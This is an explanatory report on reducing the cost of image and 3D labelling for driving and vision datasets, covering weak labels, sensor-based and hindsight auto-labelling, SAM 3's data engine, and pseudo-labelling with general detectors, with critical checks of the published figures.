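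The gap was widest with small budgets. The model scored 67.5 with 58 hours of coarse labels and 37.2 with 75 hours of fine labels. Most of that difference came from the training method. When Das and colleagues also trained the fine-label model on unlabelled images, it scored 62.0, which cut the gap from 30 points to 5.5. With about four times the budget, the gap was 1.4 points.

Coarse labels also did better on some classes than others. Several rare classes gained, and the score for riders rose from 60.6 to 64.7. Das and colleagues attribute this to a training step that pasted objects from the computer-generated scenes into the real photographs, which made the examples more varied. For pavements, where the exact edge matters, the score fell from 84.5 to 78.2. An average doesn't show this trade-off, which could be a bad one for a car that has to stay off the pavement. A team with the budget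 for both types of label can train first on the coarse and computer-generated images and then on the fine ones, which gave a score of 81.8 for 6,795 hours of labelling.

Scribbles are cheaper still. In *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?*, Das, Kukleva and colleagues (2026) compared four types of label on the same 2,975 Cityscapes images. They trained models on the labels alone and on labels expanded with Segment Anything (SAM), Meta's model that outlines an object from a click or a box.

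| Label | Hours for all images | Score, labels alone | Score with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per class | 37 | 51.8 | 58.5 |
| Scribbles | 109 | 62.6 | 71.5 |
| Coarse outlines | 347 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| Fine masks | 4,463 | 76.0 | – |

Scribbles with SAM reached 94 percent of the score of fine masks in about 2 percent of the hours, although the time per scribbled image is an estimate based on earlier work. With a budget of only 109 hours, scribbles beat fine masks by 18.5 points. However, when the team simply passed the scribbles to SAM as a set of clicks, the score fell to 24.2, far below that of the scribbles alone. This was partly because SAM is built to outline one object at a time, and the scribbles for a class such as "person" can cover several people. Treating each connected region separately and choosing the outline that best fitted the scribble solved much of the problem.

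### Mixing label types

Objects in the same image may need different kinds of label. Wilms and colleagues give the example of a person sitting on a bench. SAM can outline the person from a click on the middle of the person, but the person hides the middle of the bench, so a click there produces the wrong outline and the bench needs a box instead.

They tried many such rules on COCO and settled on a simple one, which gives a point to objects with a smooth outline and a box to everything else. They used SAM to turn the points and boxes into masks, then trained a standard model on the masks. On COCO, average precision was 34.7, compared with 36.6 for hand-drawn masks, and the estimated labelling time fell from 651 to 115 seconds per image. On Cityscapes, average precision was 29.0, compared with 32.0, and the estimated time fell from 1,440 to 102 seconds. Assigning the same numbers of points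 and boxes at random gave only 32.5 on COCO and 26.6 on Cityscapes, so the rule itself made a difference.

The saving in practice would be smaller. COCO has about 7.6 outlined objects per image, and finding and naming them at 43 seconds each takes about 330 seconds, so the 115 seconds can't include a search that thorough. Adding the search time to both labelling times reduces the saving on COCO from 82 percent to about 55 percent. Wilms and colleagues also used the existing masks to decide which objects had smooth outlines, whereas real labellers would have to judge this by eye.

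Mixing also lets a team use old box labels that would otherwise be of little use for outlining objects. On Pascal VOC, adding about 27,000 boxes to about 7,000 masks raised average precision from 28.8 to 38.5. On BDD100K, adding 822,000 boxes to 89,000 masks raised it from 22.9 to 26.3. For a company with years of box labels, this could be the cheapest improvement available, because it requires no new labelling.

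A team starting with no labels has to decide how much of its budget to spend on each type of label, and the best split varies between datasets. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) proposes choosing the split in stages. The team spends part of the budget, trains several models on different mixtures of the labels it has, estimates which mixture would improve accuracy most for the money, and buys the next batch accordingly. In experiments, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed split, which a team couldn't have known beforehand.

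## Can other sensors, geometry and hindsight supply the labels?

Points, boxes and scribbles take less time than masks, but a person still has to make each one. Software can take over the job only if it has information that the system in the car lacks, since otherwise it would pass on its own mistakes. Labelling software often has that information for recorded driving because it can run after the drive is over. It can use later frames, extra sensors and recordings of other trips past the same place. It also has more computing time than the car, which has to interpret each moment within milliseconds from its own sensors.

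More computing time helps even without new information. *Technically Speaking* (2021), a post by the driverless-car company Motional, explains that cost and energy use limit the computer in a car. An offline model, which runs on servers after the drive, can be much larger. Li and colleagues tested the benefit at Waymo by training a model with 25 million parameters to reproduce the output of their best model for 160,000 steps, and then on human labels for 40,000 steps. It scored 4.7 percent higher than the same model trained on human labels for all 200,000 steps. People had already labelled these recordings, so for most of the training the large model's output was more useful than the human labels. This is probably because the output contains graded scores for several possible positions, whereas a labeller draws a single box.

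### Labelling once in 3D

A lamp post that appears in 50 photographs is still one lamp post. If software knows where the camera was for each photograph, it can calculate where the post should appear. For an object X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres ahead,

pixels to the right of centre = f × X / Z

where f is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a post 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 100 pixels right of centre. When the car has driven 10 metres further, the post appears 200 pixels right of centre. A person who marks it once in 3D has labelled it in both photographs and in every other one that shows it.

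Liao, Xie and Geiger (2021) labelled 73.7 kilometres of suburban driving this way in *KITTI-360*. They combined laser scans and stereo photographs into a 3D scene for each stretch of about 200 metres. Annotators enclosed the objects in cuboids and ellipsoids, and drew the outline of the road from above. For a moving car, they set the size once and the position at a few moments. Software filled in the other positions by assuming that the car moved smoothly.

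These shapes are too rough to serve as masks, so a second program refines them. It restricts each pixel to the classes whose shapes lie along its line of sight, then chooses among those classes using the 3D points, the neighbouring pixels and the predictions of a segmentation network. On static objects, the full method scored 81.2 on the usual 100-point overlap scale, compared with 49.4 for projecting the shapes and smoothing the result.

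A stretch took about three hours to label and contained 240 frames on average, which is 0.75 minutes per frame. Liao and colleagues compare this with Cityscapes, where coarse labels took 7 minutes per image and fine labels took 1.5 hours. Their other comparison is fairer, because nobody would draw fine masks on every frame of a video. In that comparison, a team draws masks on every tenth frame and has software carry the labels across the gaps. At an hour per image, this would take 20 hours for 200 frames, about seven times as long as labelling in 3D, and the best such method scored only 72.1. Labelling in 3D also saves more time as the number of cameras grows, since the same 3D labels work for all of them.

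The program gives each pixel a confidence score. Among the 70 percent of pixels with the highest scores, it labelled static objects correctly 98.4 percent of the time. Cityscapes' coarse labels, which cover a similar share of the image, are about as accurate but took nine times as long to produce. The two datasets have different streets and classes, so the comparison is rough.

Moving objects scored 63.5. By the formula above, a box misplaced by 10 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres shifts the label by 5 pixels. Pedestrians also change shape as they walk, so laser points from successive frames don't fit together neatly. Other errors occurred on distant buildings, where there were no 3D points, and on fences and trees, whose edges are hard to label even by hand.

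### Borrowing a sensor

A lidar measures distance directly, while a camera system has to learn to estimate it. A company can therefore fit lidars to some test cars and use them to label video for cars that have only cameras. Software projects each laser point into the video frame and uses the measured distance as the training target for that pixel. Radar can supply speed labels in the same way, because it measures how fast an object is approaching or moving away.

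*PhysWAM* (2026) trains a driving model with distance and lidar targets from 1,192 existing driving logs, with no additional hand labelling. The training also uses the 3D boxes and maps in those logs, so the method still depends on earlier labelling. According to TechTalks, Tesla also used radar data when it labelled video with distances and speeds. The system trained on that video was meant to work from cameras alone, so it would have to estimate the distances and speeds that radar had helped to label.

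The extra sensor can be on a drone. A car's lidar usually records only one or two sides of another vehicle, so a labeller has to guess the rest. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) adds a view from above, which shows the vehicle's whole outline. The team tested the labels on a reference car whose size and position they knew accurately. Hand-made labels didn't match this car perfectly, so a comparison with human labels alone can count a correct box as slightly wrong. Adding the aerial information to LISO, an existing method that learns from lidar without human labels, raised average precision from 29.8 to 83.0 for boxes seen from above and from 13.0 to 49.0 for 3D boxes. The 3D scores are lower because they also count height, which is probably hard to measure from overhead.

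### Using what happened next

If a car in the next lane moves in front of the recording car four seconds into a clip, software can go back and label those four seconds "about to change lane", so no one has to judge the other driver's intentions. Tesla has used this method for cars that cut in. A network trained on such clips can learn early signs of a lane change, such as an indicator light or a slight drift towards the line.

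Hindsight can also help identify an object or measure its size. Motional gives the example of two distant lights at night, which could be an approaching car or street lamps. It becomes clear which they are once the recording car gets closer. A lorry's length is hard to estimate from behind but easy to measure when the car overtakes it, and the software can then apply that length to every earlier frame.

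Hindsight also makes it easier to locate objects that are briefly out of view. Suppose a pedestrian walks at a steady speed and disappears behind a van for one frame. Each measured position has a random error of typical size s. A system in the car has only the past, so it extends the line through the last two positions:

estimate = 2 × last position − position before that

The typical error of this estimate is √(4 + 1) × s, or about 2.2s. An offline program can instead average the positions just before and just after the gap, which gives a typical error of √(1/4 + 1/4) × s, or about 0.7s. One later frame cuts the error by more than two thirds, and the advantage grows if the pedestrian is hidden for longer or changes speed.

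In *MotionSync* (2026), Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm measured how much this improves training. They first tracked objects using only past frames, as a car must. They then used the complete recording to smooth the tracks, join fragments and fill gaps, except where filling a gap would have required an impossible acceleration. They trained the same detector on different mixtures of labels for the Waymo dataset.

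| Hand labels | Labels for the other recordings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 53.6 |
| 10% | Software, past frames only | 59.1 |
| 10% | Software, complete recording | 62.4 |
| 25% | Software, complete recording | 65.3 |
| 100% | – | 67.4 |

With 10 percent of the hand labels, the software's labels closed 64 percent of the gap to full hand labelling when the software used hindsight, and 40 percent when it didn't. A tenth of the hand labels gave about 80 percent of the full score even without software labels, so the result Ahuja and colleagues emphasise, 96.9 percent of the full score with a quarter of the hand labels, is less impressive than it sounds.

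They also retrained the tracker on its own output. Training on the uncorrected tracks made it worse, while training on the corrected tracks gave 73 percent of the benefit of human labels. The differences were small, around one point on a tracking score, but they are in the direction one would expect, since the uncorrected tracks contained only the tracker's own guesses and the corrected ones contained information from later frames.

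### Tesla's pipeline, from clip to label

Tesla described the most ambitious combination of these methods at its AI Day in August 2021. Ashok Elluswamy, who worked on its driver-assistance software, explained how the company labelled clips of 45 seconds to a minute from its test cars and customers' cars. Each clip contained video and measurements of the car's motion. Servers ran large neural networks over the video to mark regions, estimate distances and match points between frames. Other software then combined the results into one 3D scene.

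Tesla reconstructed the road surface by training a network that took a position on the ground and returned its height and a class, such as kerb or lane line. Software projected millions of these points into the images from all eight cameras, compared them with the regions already marked in those images, and adjusted the surface until they matched across the whole clip.

One trip covers only a strip of road around the car's path, so Tesla combined clips from different trips through the same place. In the example Elluswamy showed, software aligned 16 trips by matching their road edges and lane lines. A lane line that a lorry hides on one trip may be visible on another, and the labels can extend to parts of a junction that a given car never reached. Tesla used the result to label the clips and didn't maintain it as a map. People could then clean up errors or add details, but didn't have to.

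Elluswamy illustrated the speed of the process with a clip in which a lorry dumped snow on the car behind it. The car's network lost track of the vehicle ahead when the snow obscured it. Tesla collected similar clips from its fleet, and the pipeline labelled about 10,000 of them within a week. Elluswamy said labelling them by hand would have taken several months.

A rough calculation supports the scale of this claim. A car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 450 metres in 45 seconds. At the KITTI-360 rate of three hours per 200 metres, one clip would take almost seven hours to label, and 10,000 clips would take about 68,000 hours. Tesla's thousand or so labellers could have done that in under two weeks if they had done nothing else, so the "several months" figure is presumably based on a smaller team or slower work.

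Tesla said it had produced over 10 billion labels on 2.5 million clips for the project to remove radar from its cars, so the pipeline clearly worked at scale. But Tesla didn't publish error rates for these labels and chose which clips to show, so without an independent test, nobody outside the company can tell how good the labels were.

### Waymo's comparison with human labellers

*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes and tests Waymo's 3D Auto Labeling system, which uses only lidar. A large detector first finds objects using five successive scans at a time, and a tracker links the detections. The software then collects all the laser points from each object's track and classifies the object as stationary or moving. For a parked car, it merges the points from every frame and fits a single box. For a moving car, it fits a box to each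 frame using the neighbouring frames and the path of the whole track.

Access to later frames helped most with parked vehicles. In a test that counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.8, the software got 56.9 percent of parked vehicles right with the complete recording and 49.2 percent with past frames only. For moving vehicles, the figures were 65.8 and 62.7 percent. This is probably because the recording car gets its best view of a parked vehicle later, as it drives past.

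Qi and colleagues then had experienced labellers relabel five 20-second recordings, with three people working independently on each. They scored only the vehicle labels, comparing both the people's and the software's with the dataset's published labels.

| Average precision | Human labels | Software labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3D boxes, overlap 0.7 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| 3D boxes, overlap 0.8 | 60.5 | 56.9 |
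| Seen from above, overlap 0.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| Seen from above, overlap 0.8 | 86.3 | 87.6 |

The software came close to the people on most measures and beat them on one. Its main weakness was height, which doesn't affect scores in the view from above. The people were also not very consistent, as their 3D boxes overlapped the published ones by only 81 percent on average.

Average overlap overstates how well the software labelled distant vehicles. Beyond 50 metres, its boxes overlapped the published ones by 76 percent on average, compared with 73 percent for people. But it matched only 5,338 boxes at that distance, while people matched 6,135. Some of its apparent precision may have come from leaving out the hardest vehicles.

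The offline system's labels were nearly as good as human ones for training. A small detector scored 71.2 when people had labelled all the recordings, 64.3 with only a tenth of those labels, and 70.0 when the system labelled the other nine tenths. The system's labels also helped the detector adapt to a new area for which it had no human labels. It scored 59.4 there without any recordings from the area, 60.3 when it trained on its own predictions, and 64.2 when it trained on the system's labels.

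Waymo and Motional soon released data labelled by software. Waymo (2021) used its offline system to label a public dataset for predicting how road users will move. Motional announced nuPlan, which has 1,800 hours of driving from four cities and no hand-made labels. Its hand-labelled nuScenes dataset covers about five hours. Motional wrote that its system was "approaching the same level of accuracy as human-labeled data" but gave no figures. It also said labelling new recordings now took hours instead of weeks, so it could retrain its cars on an unexpected road closure the same day.

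### Better than people, by one measure

Later systems passed the human scores in Waymo's test. On the same five recordings, *DetZero* (2023) scored 3.8 points above the average labeller for 3D boxes at an overlap of 0.7, and 4.9 points above 3D Auto Labeling. *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026) credits CTRL, another 2023 system, with beating human accuracy on Waymo data too.

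These results come from a small test of five 20-second recordings, less than two minutes of driving, and the published labels used as the answer key also came from people. *DetZero* describes the human labellers as working from single frames, in which case they lacked the software's hindsight. Qi and colleagues' account suggests otherwise, since they report one label per track and the use of the dataset's usual procedure. Either way, the test shows that software can place a box around a vehicle about as well as a trained person, but not that it detects everything a person would.

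Newer work has focused more on using such labels at scale. The training set that Li and colleagues described in 2026 has 431 billion 3D boxes from 169,000 hours of driving, roughly 36,000 times as many boxes as Waymo's hand-labelled public set. The offline system that made most of the boxes used several sensors as well as past and future frames. Li and colleagues trained only on boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3 from the system.

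### Where the software still needs people

Karpathy said at AI Day that people are better at meaning, while computers are better at geometry and tracking. Recent methods divide the work along similar lines. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) uses lidars fixed beside the road, which scan the same place repeatedly. Points that keep reappearing probably belong to the background, and the rest to something that moves. This produces boxes without human labels, but movement alone doesn't show whether an object is a wheelchair or a pushchair.

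*From Binary to Semantic* (2025) also separates detecting occupied space from identifying what fills it, but within one labelling system. It divides the scene into small cubes and gives the model the occupied ones in advance, so the model only has to name what is in them. The model still needs labelled examples to learn the names.

A labelling model can't name a class it wasn't trained on. *DriveOSS* (2026) presents a dataset of unusual objects on the road. A network proposed labels for ordinary classes, but people had to find and mark every unknown object by hand. *DriveOSS* also considers whether the network's proposals influenced the people who corrected them. If so, a model of the same design might score unusually high on the finished labels. It scored 35.0, well below two other models at 58.4 and 54.1. This is evidence against an influence but, as *DriveOSS* acknowledges, doesn't rule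 it out.

Relations between objects can be harder to label than the objects themselves. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), rules and models label the relations they can identify reliably, and the complex or ambiguous ones go to a vision-language model and then to a human reviewer. (Such models, which work with both images and text, can also help with geometry. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) uses one to infer facts about a vehicle and reports faster and better 3D labelling.)

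Hindsight also doesn't help when no later frame gives a better view. If a lorry turns off before the recording car can overtake it, the car never records its full length. A pedestrian who appears for half a second between two parked vans produces only a few laser points and a track too short to be worth smoothing. Recording the same place on several trips helps to reconstruct the road but not the pedestrian, who won't be there on the next trip.

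Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. In Qi and colleagues' examples, the system missed seated people and heavily hidden objects, and it mistook some car-shaped objects for cars. *DetZero* labelled fewer distant pedestrians than human labellers did. A detector trained on its labels raised fewer false alarms, perhaps partly because it had learned to report fewer distant people.

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pedestrians, 1,000 of them sitting, and labellers miss one pedestrian in ten at random. A model minimises its average loss by predicting, for each example, the share of similar examples that have a label. That share is 0.9 for both sitting and standing people, so a well-trained model will still detect nearly all of them. Now suppose software labels everyone who is standing and nobody who is sitting. It also labels 9,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians, but the share for sitting people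 is now zero, so the model learns to treat them as background.

Both sets of labels would have the same recall of 90 percent in an audit that reports a single figure, so auditors need to count errors separately for each kind of object and situation. They also need people to find the objects that the software missed. A test set labelled by the same software would also lack boxes around sitting pedestrians, so a model that missed all of them could still get a perfect score.

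## Can general vision models replace human labellers?

Offline driving software can measure a wheelchair precisely, but it can't identify one unless its training data included labelled wheelchairs. A general vision model might supply the missing label. It learns from a huge and varied collection of images, often paired with text, and can then look for almost any object that a user names or clicks on.

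For everyday objects in ordinary photographs, general vision models now produce labels that train a detector nearly as well as human labels do. Their labels for street scenes and specialised subjects are much worse.

### From clicks to phrases

Meta built the training set for its 2023 model, *Segment Anything*, with a data engine, a cycle in which a model proposes labels, people correct its errors and developers retrain it on the result. At first, labellers clicked on objects and an early version of the model turned the clicks into outlines. The time per outline fell from 34 to 14 seconds as the model improved. Later, the model outlined the easy objects by itself and labellers added those it had missed. In the last stage, the model produced 1.1 billion outlines without labellers by outlining whatever lay under a grid of points on each of 11 million images.

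The masks produced by the Segment Anything Model (SAM) had no class names. The model could separate a bus from the road, but a person still had to label it as a bus. Naming had taken COCO's workers 28.8 seconds per object. SAM 2 (2024) extended the method to video. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, added names by accepting short phrases such as "yellow school bus" as prompts.

Names also make new errors possible. SAM 3 can outline the wrong kind of object, miss some of the right ones, or mark something when the image contains no match at all. The data engine in *SAM 3* has five steps to catch these errors:

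1. Phrase proposal. One model writes a caption for the image and another picks out the noun phrases. Software adds phrases for similar things that are not in the image. For a grey Siamese cat, it might add "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", but only if the current version of SAM 3 wrongly marks something for that phrase.
2. Mask proposal. SAM 3 outlines everything it matches to each phrase.
3. Mask check. A person or an AI checker accepts or rejects each outline.
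4. Completeness check. A person or an AI checker decides whether the accepted outlines cover every matching object.
5. Human correction. If objects are missing, a person adds, removes or edits outlines, using clicks and the 2023 model. One outline can cover a crowd that nobody could separate, and the person can reject a phrase that is too vague.

In the first phase, people did all the checking, covering 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. Meta then trained AI checkers on their verdicts, and the next phase added 122 million pairs. A further phase added 19.5 million, with more crowded images, rarer objects and new kinds of picture. Meta retrained SAM 3 thirteen times during the last two phases. It also ran the engine without people on 39 million images, which produced 1.4 billion outlines.

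### How human verdicts trained the AI checkers

Each check is a multiple-choice question, with five possible answers for a mask and six for completeness. The developers drew the proposed outlines or boxes on the image, added a short version of the labellers' instructions, and trained Llama 3.2, one of Meta's models for text and images, to give the answer a person had chosen. Corrections supplied more examples, because the checker should accept an outline that a person added by hand. The first round of training used over 200 million examples of both tasks. The developers then trained a separate checker for each task on around 10 million of the best human verdicts.

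The AI checkers were tested on items that several people had judged, with one person's answer set aside and the majority of the others treated as correct. On masks, the AI checker agreed with the majority 77.7 percent of the time, and the single person agreed with it 75 percent of the time. On completeness, the figures were 81.1 percent for the AI checker and 81.8 percent for the person.

*SAM 3* describes its checking model as matching or surpassing human accuracy, but the test measures agreement with the majority of labellers. A model trained on millions of human verdicts learns the answer labellers usually give, while each labeller has individual habits and makes occasional mistakes. The model can therefore agree with the majority more often than one person does without being any better at spotting bad outlines. If most labellers miss the same kind of object, a model that also misses it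 is scored as correct.

The mask checker usually did as well as people on new kinds of image without further training. The completeness checker usually did worse at first and needed a few thousand human verdicts from the new field. This makes sense because faults in an outline, such as holes and ragged edges, look much the same in any field, but noticing that an object is missing requires recognising it.

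### Where the time savings came from

In Meta's timing test on food and drink, the proposed outlines alone accounted for very little of the time saved. The table gives the times for one image and one phrase.

| Set-up | Average (seconds) | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no proposals | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| One person, starting from proposed outlines | 86 | 205 | 70 |
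| Proposed outlines, people check and correct in separate steps | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| Proposed outlines, AI checks, people correct | 23 | 152 | 6 |

Giving a labeller the proposed outlines saved four seconds. Splitting the job into two quick checks and a correction saved another 36 seconds, all on phrases for absent objects. The AI checkers then saved 27 more.

The averages depend on Meta's mix, in which 88.5 percent of phrases name something that isn't in the picture. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the time would fall from 154 to 79 seconds, so the work would go twice as fast instead of four times as fast. The saving on absent objects is also unusually large for food, because labellers had to look up unfamiliar dishes before they could rule them out. On the other hand, neither SAM 3 nor the checkers had trained on this kind of picture, and the engine should need less correction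 once they have.

Proposals made video labelling slower. When the object was present, labelling a clip for one phrase took 38 minutes by hand and 54 minutes when people started from the model's proposals and did all the checks themselves. People found 9 percent more objects with proposals, probably because these pointed them to objects they would otherwise have missed. The extra time added about a quarter of an object per clip, so each additional object took about an hour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missing object does. AI checkers, which the test didn't include, might have saved some of the extra time.

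### How Meta scores the result

The usual average precision doesn't work well with millions of possible phrases, most of which appear once or never in a test set. Meta therefore multiplies two measures:

score = 100 × outline accuracy × presence accuracy

Outline accuracy covers only images that contain the object. It is an F1 score, which combines false and missing outlines in one number:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed)

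Meta calculates it at the same ten levels of required overlap as COCO and averages the results. Presence accuracy measures whether the model marks something when the object is there and nothing when it isn't. It is a correlation, on which a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

As an example, take 100 pairs of an image and a phrase, 20 of which have a matching object. A model marks something in 18 of those 20, and wrongly in 8 of the other 80. It leaves 72 pairs correctly unmarked and misses 2, so its presence accuracy is

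(18 × 72 − 8 × 2) / √(26 × 20 × 80 × 74) ≈ 0.73

The numbers under the root are the counts of pairs the model marked, pairs with the object, pairs without the object and pairs the model left unmarked. If the model's outline accuracy is 0.65, its score is 100 × 0.65 × 0.73, or about 47.

The phrases for absent objects mainly improve presence accuracy. When the developers added 30 of them per image to a shorter training run, outline accuracy hardly changed, but presence accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.68, which raised the score from 28.3 to 43.0.

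On Meta's main test, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored 72.8. People score below 100 because they disagree about what a phrase covers. Their score is still generous, since it compares the two of three labellers who agreed most. On the part of the test with three full sets of labels, the best pairs scored 76.2 and random pairs scored 55.5. SAM 3's score is generous in a similar way, because Meta compares its answer with all three labellers' answers and keeps the best match.

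### Human-corrected labels against automatic ones

Meta compared the two kinds of label by training a simplified SAM 3 on each. On web images with phrases from captions, the model scored 40.3 with human-corrected labels and 34.5 with automatic ones. On specialised food terms such as "kefir", the scores were 53.3 and 30.1. (These come from the tables in *SAM 3*. Its text gives 49.0 and 42.5 for web images, and 59.9 and 37.4 for food. The gaps are about the same either way.)

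The gap for food is weak evidence about label quality, because the automatic set used phrases from web captions and so lacked the specialised terms that the human-corrected set covered. Meta therefore ran a fairer test. It removed food and drink from the training data of SAM 3 and the AI checkers, then made three sets of labels for new food pictures. One contained SAM 3's unfiltered proposals, one contained proposals that the AI checkers had filtered, and one contained labels that humans had checked and corrected. When SAM 3 didn't recognise a food, the software prompted it with a broader category that it handled well.

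Training on the unfiltered proposals helped a little. Training on the filtered ones worked almost as well as training on the human-corrected labels and eventually matched it, even though no one had labelled any food for the filtered set. The model even outperformed the combination of SAM 3 and checkers that had labelled its training data.

This worked only when half the training examples were high-quality labels from other subjects. When the developers trained on food alone, all three sets gave worse results, and the filtered labels fell further behind the human-corrected ones, mainly because nobody had added the missing objects. The automatic labels therefore replaced human work on one new subject but still depended on a great deal of human work on others.

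Automatic labels can improve SAM 3 because the labelling system is better than the model alone. In one comparison, SAM 3 scored 54.0 by itself and 62.3 with the checkers, which closed nearly half the gap to people. The checkers are too slow for many uses, but not for offline labelling. Still, adding automatic labels to the human-corrected ones raised the simplified model's score only from 45.5 to 47.4, and Meta left the automatic set out of the final stage of training the full model's image detector.

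SAM 3 remains weak on subjects such as aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images. On a set of specialised detection tasks, its average precision was 15.2 with no examples and 36.5 after training on ten examples per class. A team in such a field may therefore be able to more than double the model's accuracy with a few hours of labelling.

### Labelling from class names alone

Meta kept people for the hard cases, but Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) tested labelling with no people in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*. They gave a dataset's class names to a general detector, kept every box above a chosen level of confidence, and trained small, fast detectors on those boxes. They tried three general detectors and four datasets in 445 training runs. All the researchers work at Voxel51, which sells software for managing and labelling image datasets, so the company benefits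 if automatic labelling looks good.

The table gives the best results for the smallest detector. Agreement is the F1 score against the human labels, multiplied by 100. The other columns show average precision, where a box counts as correct at an overlap of 0.5 or more.

| Dataset | Agreement with human labels | Detector trained on human labels | Detector trained on software labels |
|---|---|---|---|
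| Pascal VOC, 20 everyday classes | 78.5 | 75.6 | 71.8 |
| COCO, 80 everyday classes | 64.0 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| BDD100K, 10 driving classes | 49.9 | 43.4 | 29.8 |
| LVIS, 1,203 classes | 21.5 | 8.7 | 6.4 |

Detectors trained on software labels reached 93 to 95 percent of the precision of those trained on human labels on the two everyday datasets, but only 69 percent on driving images. The LVIS results mean little because the small detector failed on the dataset's 1,203 classes with either kind of label.

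Griffin and colleagues report that software labelled all four training sets in 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, for $1.18. They estimated that human labelling would take 6,700 hours, or cost $124,000 through a labelling service. They didn't time any labellers but assumed 7 seconds per box, which leaves out the time to find and name the object, so the real saving in hours could be several times larger. But the $1.18 covers one run, with settings they had already chosen by comparing results with human labels.

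The most important setting was the confidence level. Keeping only the boxes the software was sure of produced the worst detectors. For COCO, at a level of 0.8, 94 percent of the boxes were right but they covered only 30 percent of the labelled objects, and the detector scored 40.4. At 0.2, only 56 percent of the boxes were right but they covered 67 percent of the objects, and the detector scored 46.0. At 0.8, the detector learned to treat many real objects as background because they had no box.

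A larger detector can make up for worse labels. On COCO, a detector with 9.5 million parameters scored 53.8 when trained on software labels, while the smallest, with 2.6 million, scored 49.6 with human labels. Human labels raised the larger detector's score to 58.8. A team could spend its labelling budget on more powerful hardware instead, though a car or robot may have no room for it.

In driving, software labels did much worse for some classes than they did on average. For cars, the best score with software labels was 60.7, compared with 73.9 with human labels. For riders it was 4.4, compared with 31.3, and for motorcycles 4.4, compared with 32.0. Some of the general detectors never used the label "rider" at any confidence level. The software also missed small and partly hidden objects in heavy traffic.

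The class name "rider" is probably part of the problem. BDD100K uses it for a person on a bicycle or motorcycle, and a general detector may well have learned to label that person "person". Griffin and colleagues suggest using more descriptive names, which takes little effort to try. Somebody would still have to notice that a class was missing from the labels, and the classes that were nearly missing here represent some of the most vulnerable people on the road.

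### Adding a few human labels

A small number of human labels can help correct the software's boxes. Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation*, used Grounding DINO to propose boxes and then spread human answers from one box to similar-looking boxes. This produced pseudo-labels, which are a model's predictions used as training labels.

Grounding DINO describes each box with a list of 256 numbers, and similar objects tend to get similar lists. The method links every box to its nearest neighbours across the dataset. When a person labels one box, the answer passes along the links and loses weight as it travels. For an unlabelled box, the estimate is

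share for a class = weight of the answers for that class / weight of all answers

Suppose a dark shape receives two "pedestrian" answers weighted 0.6 each and one "no object" answer weighted 0.3. Its label is then 1.2 / 1.5 = 80 percent pedestrian. The total weight of 1.5 measures the amount of evidence. If the total were 0.05, the 80 percent would be unreliable because nobody would have labelled anything similar, and the shape would be a good one for a person to label next.

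A standard detector reached an average precision of 40.5 when trained on the pseudo-labels, with human labels for 1 percent of COCO's training images, compared with 40.9 with human labels for every image. Klees and colleagues describe this as nearly equal performance at 1 percent of the labelling cost.

Spreading the answers contributed little to that result. When Griffin and colleagues used the same 1 percent only to adjust Grounding DINO's confidence levels, the score was already 40.1. Grounding DINO had also learned from many earlier human labels, since the version they used had trained on Objects365, which has about 23 million boxes around everyday objects. The 1 percent therefore counts only the new labels. COCO is also an easy case because its classes are common.

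The method did much worse on street scenes. On Cityscapes, the same type of detector scored 33.7 with all the human labels, 27.9 with pseudo-labels based on a tenth of the labelled images, and 19.6 with pseudo-labels based on a hundredth. The corresponding scores on KITTI were 65.7, 32.6 and 10.9.

The KITTI result depends on which test labels are used. On the version that Penquitt and colleagues corrected, the score of a YOLOv8 detector trained on the original labels fell from 78 to 22, and detectors trained on pseudo-labels did better than those trained on the original human labels. On the corrected version of Cityscapes, detectors trained on human labels still did best, so pseudo-labels are weaker on street scenes, but by less than the original KITTI result suggests.

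Combining several general models didn't help either. On COCO, Grounding DINO found 61.4 percent of the labelled objects. Adding two other general detectors raised this to 61.5 percent and produced more false boxes. The three detectors apparently miss the same objects, so agreement between them is poor evidence that a label set is complete.

In these experiments, Klees and colleagues took the answers from existing labels instead of asking people, so they measured how many labels the method needs but not how long people would take to give them.

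### Using the general model directly

A team could also skip the training set and run a general model on every image it wants to analyse. This avoids paying for labels but costs more per image. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) compared a trained detector, YOLOv8, with two vision-language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.

The calculation assumes 100 classes with 100 images each and three boxes per image. At 36 cents per box including fees and quality control, the labels cost $10,800, and training and hardware add $816. Each image then costs 0.004 cents with the trained detector and 0.025 cents with Gemini, so the trained detector becomes cheaper after

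$11,616 / ($0.00025 − $0.00004) ≈ 55 million images

That is about 150,000 images a day for a year. On 5,000 COCO images, the trained detector was right 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for GPT-4 and 68.5 percent for Gemini.

The formula is useful, but the figure of 55 million isn't reliable. The labelling cost covers 30,000 boxes, whereas the detector that scored 91.2 percent was trained on about 860,000. At 36 cents each, those boxes would cost $310,000, which would raise the break-even point to about 1.5 billion images. The study's table of total costs doesn't fit the formula either, since it still shows the trained detector as more expensive at 200 million images. Al-Hamadani also dates the tests to October 2024, months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash.

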